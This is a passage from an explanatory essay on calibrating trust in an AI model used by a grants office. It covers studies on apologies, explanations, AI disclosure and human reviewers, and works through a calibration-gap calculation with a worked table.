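Lost trust can do more harm than the fault that caused it. Suppose the grants office repairs its model, but the officials now reject 15% of its correct recommendations instead of 5%. Those extra rejections add about 95 errors a month, while the fault had added 50 wrong recommendations.

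An apology can help restore trust, but it can also lead people to trust a system that is still unreliable. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), a robot guided people badly through a simulated building, then offered to lead them out in an emergency. An apology straight after the mistake did little, but the same apology when the emergency arose made people more likely to follow the robot, although its navigation had not improved.

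Explanations can have a similar effect. Chu and colleagues asked 22 clinicians to diagnose lung conditions with an AI that explained itself in one of four formats. Highlighted text earned the highest trust ratings, although the format did not change the AI's reliability. The format also made no significant difference to the clinicians' accuracy, but they were right about 96% of the time even when the AI was less reliable, which left little room for improvement.

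Being open about AI use can reduce trust, at least at first. In 13 experiments in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people trusted those who said nothing about using AI more than those who disclosed it. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. These experiments mostly concern ordinary work such as marking or writing, and they don't test how an applicant reacts to a letter admitting a wrongful refusal. The office owes her the explanation anyway, and if it says nothing, she may well hear about the fault from the newspaper.

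### Why a human reviewer reassures people

Organisations often try to reassure the public by promising that a person makes the final decision. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review by researchers who study oversight, finds strong evidence that human oversight makes people more willing to accept AI, but much weaker evidence that it improves decisions. Much of the research on acceptance relies on imagined situations, so it measures attitudes more than behaviour.

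The effect also has limits. In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), people rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI had contributed to it, even when they thought a doctor had too.

People reasonably want a human reviewer because they expect a person to catch mistakes, consider individual circumstances, explain the decision, listen to objections and take responsibility. But they usually can't see whether the reviewer does any of this. Applicants to the grants office would probably be reassured that an official decides every case, even though the officials' review increased the number of errors in the bad month.

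The In-Mind review describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly. A doctor who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would reduce accuracy to 80%, while one who never overruled it would leave accuracy at 90%. Patients would see a doctor's signature in both cases, but it would justify extra trust only if the doctor could tell which diagnoses were wrong. A hospital could give patients better grounds for trust by publishing how many deliberately planted errors its doctors catch, or how often a second opinion changes a diagnosis.

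### Measuring trust calibration

To measure calibration, an office needs to know what people believe about the system, how they act on its output and how reliable it really is. The grants office could ask its officials, "Out of 100 recommendations, how many do you think are right?" It can then calculate:

calibration gap = share people think is right − share that is right

A positive gap means too much trust and a negative one too little. Suppose the officials answer 95 for every kind of applicant, and accept 95% of recommendations in each group:

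| | Wages, pensions or benefits | Self-employed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations a month | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Officials think are right | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Actually right | 98.75% | 80% | 95% |
| Calibration gap | −3.75 points | +15 points | 0 |
| Officials accept | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The overall gap is zero, yet officials reject only 10 of the 200 recommendations for self-employed applicants. The model gets 40 of those 200 wrong, so officials must accept at least 30 wrong ones. To keep gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out, the office can ignore their signs and weight each by its group's share of files. This gives 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 15, or 6 percentage points.

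The office needs to track what officials do as well as what they say in the survey, because the two can differ. After the newspaper story, an official might say that only 70% of recommendations are right but still accept nearly all of them because there are too many files to check. Better information would not help that official, who already trusts the model too little and needs more time. Another official might give the correct figure of 95% but reject correct recommendations and accept incorrect ones, so the office should compare the survey with its overreliance and under-reliance rates.

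A higher trust score is therefore a poor goal by itself. If the officials correctly believed that the model was right for 80% of self-employed applicants, a campaign that raised their estimate to 95% would make their trust less accurate. Better presentation, a well-timed apology or a prominent human signature might raise the score without preventing any wrongful refusals.

The same applies to the public. The office could ask applicants how many refusals they think are wrong, compare their answers with the panel's findings, and track whether fewer people apply or appeal. A fall in appeals after a campaign to build trust could mean that decisions have improved, or that wrongly refused applicants now assume the official was right.
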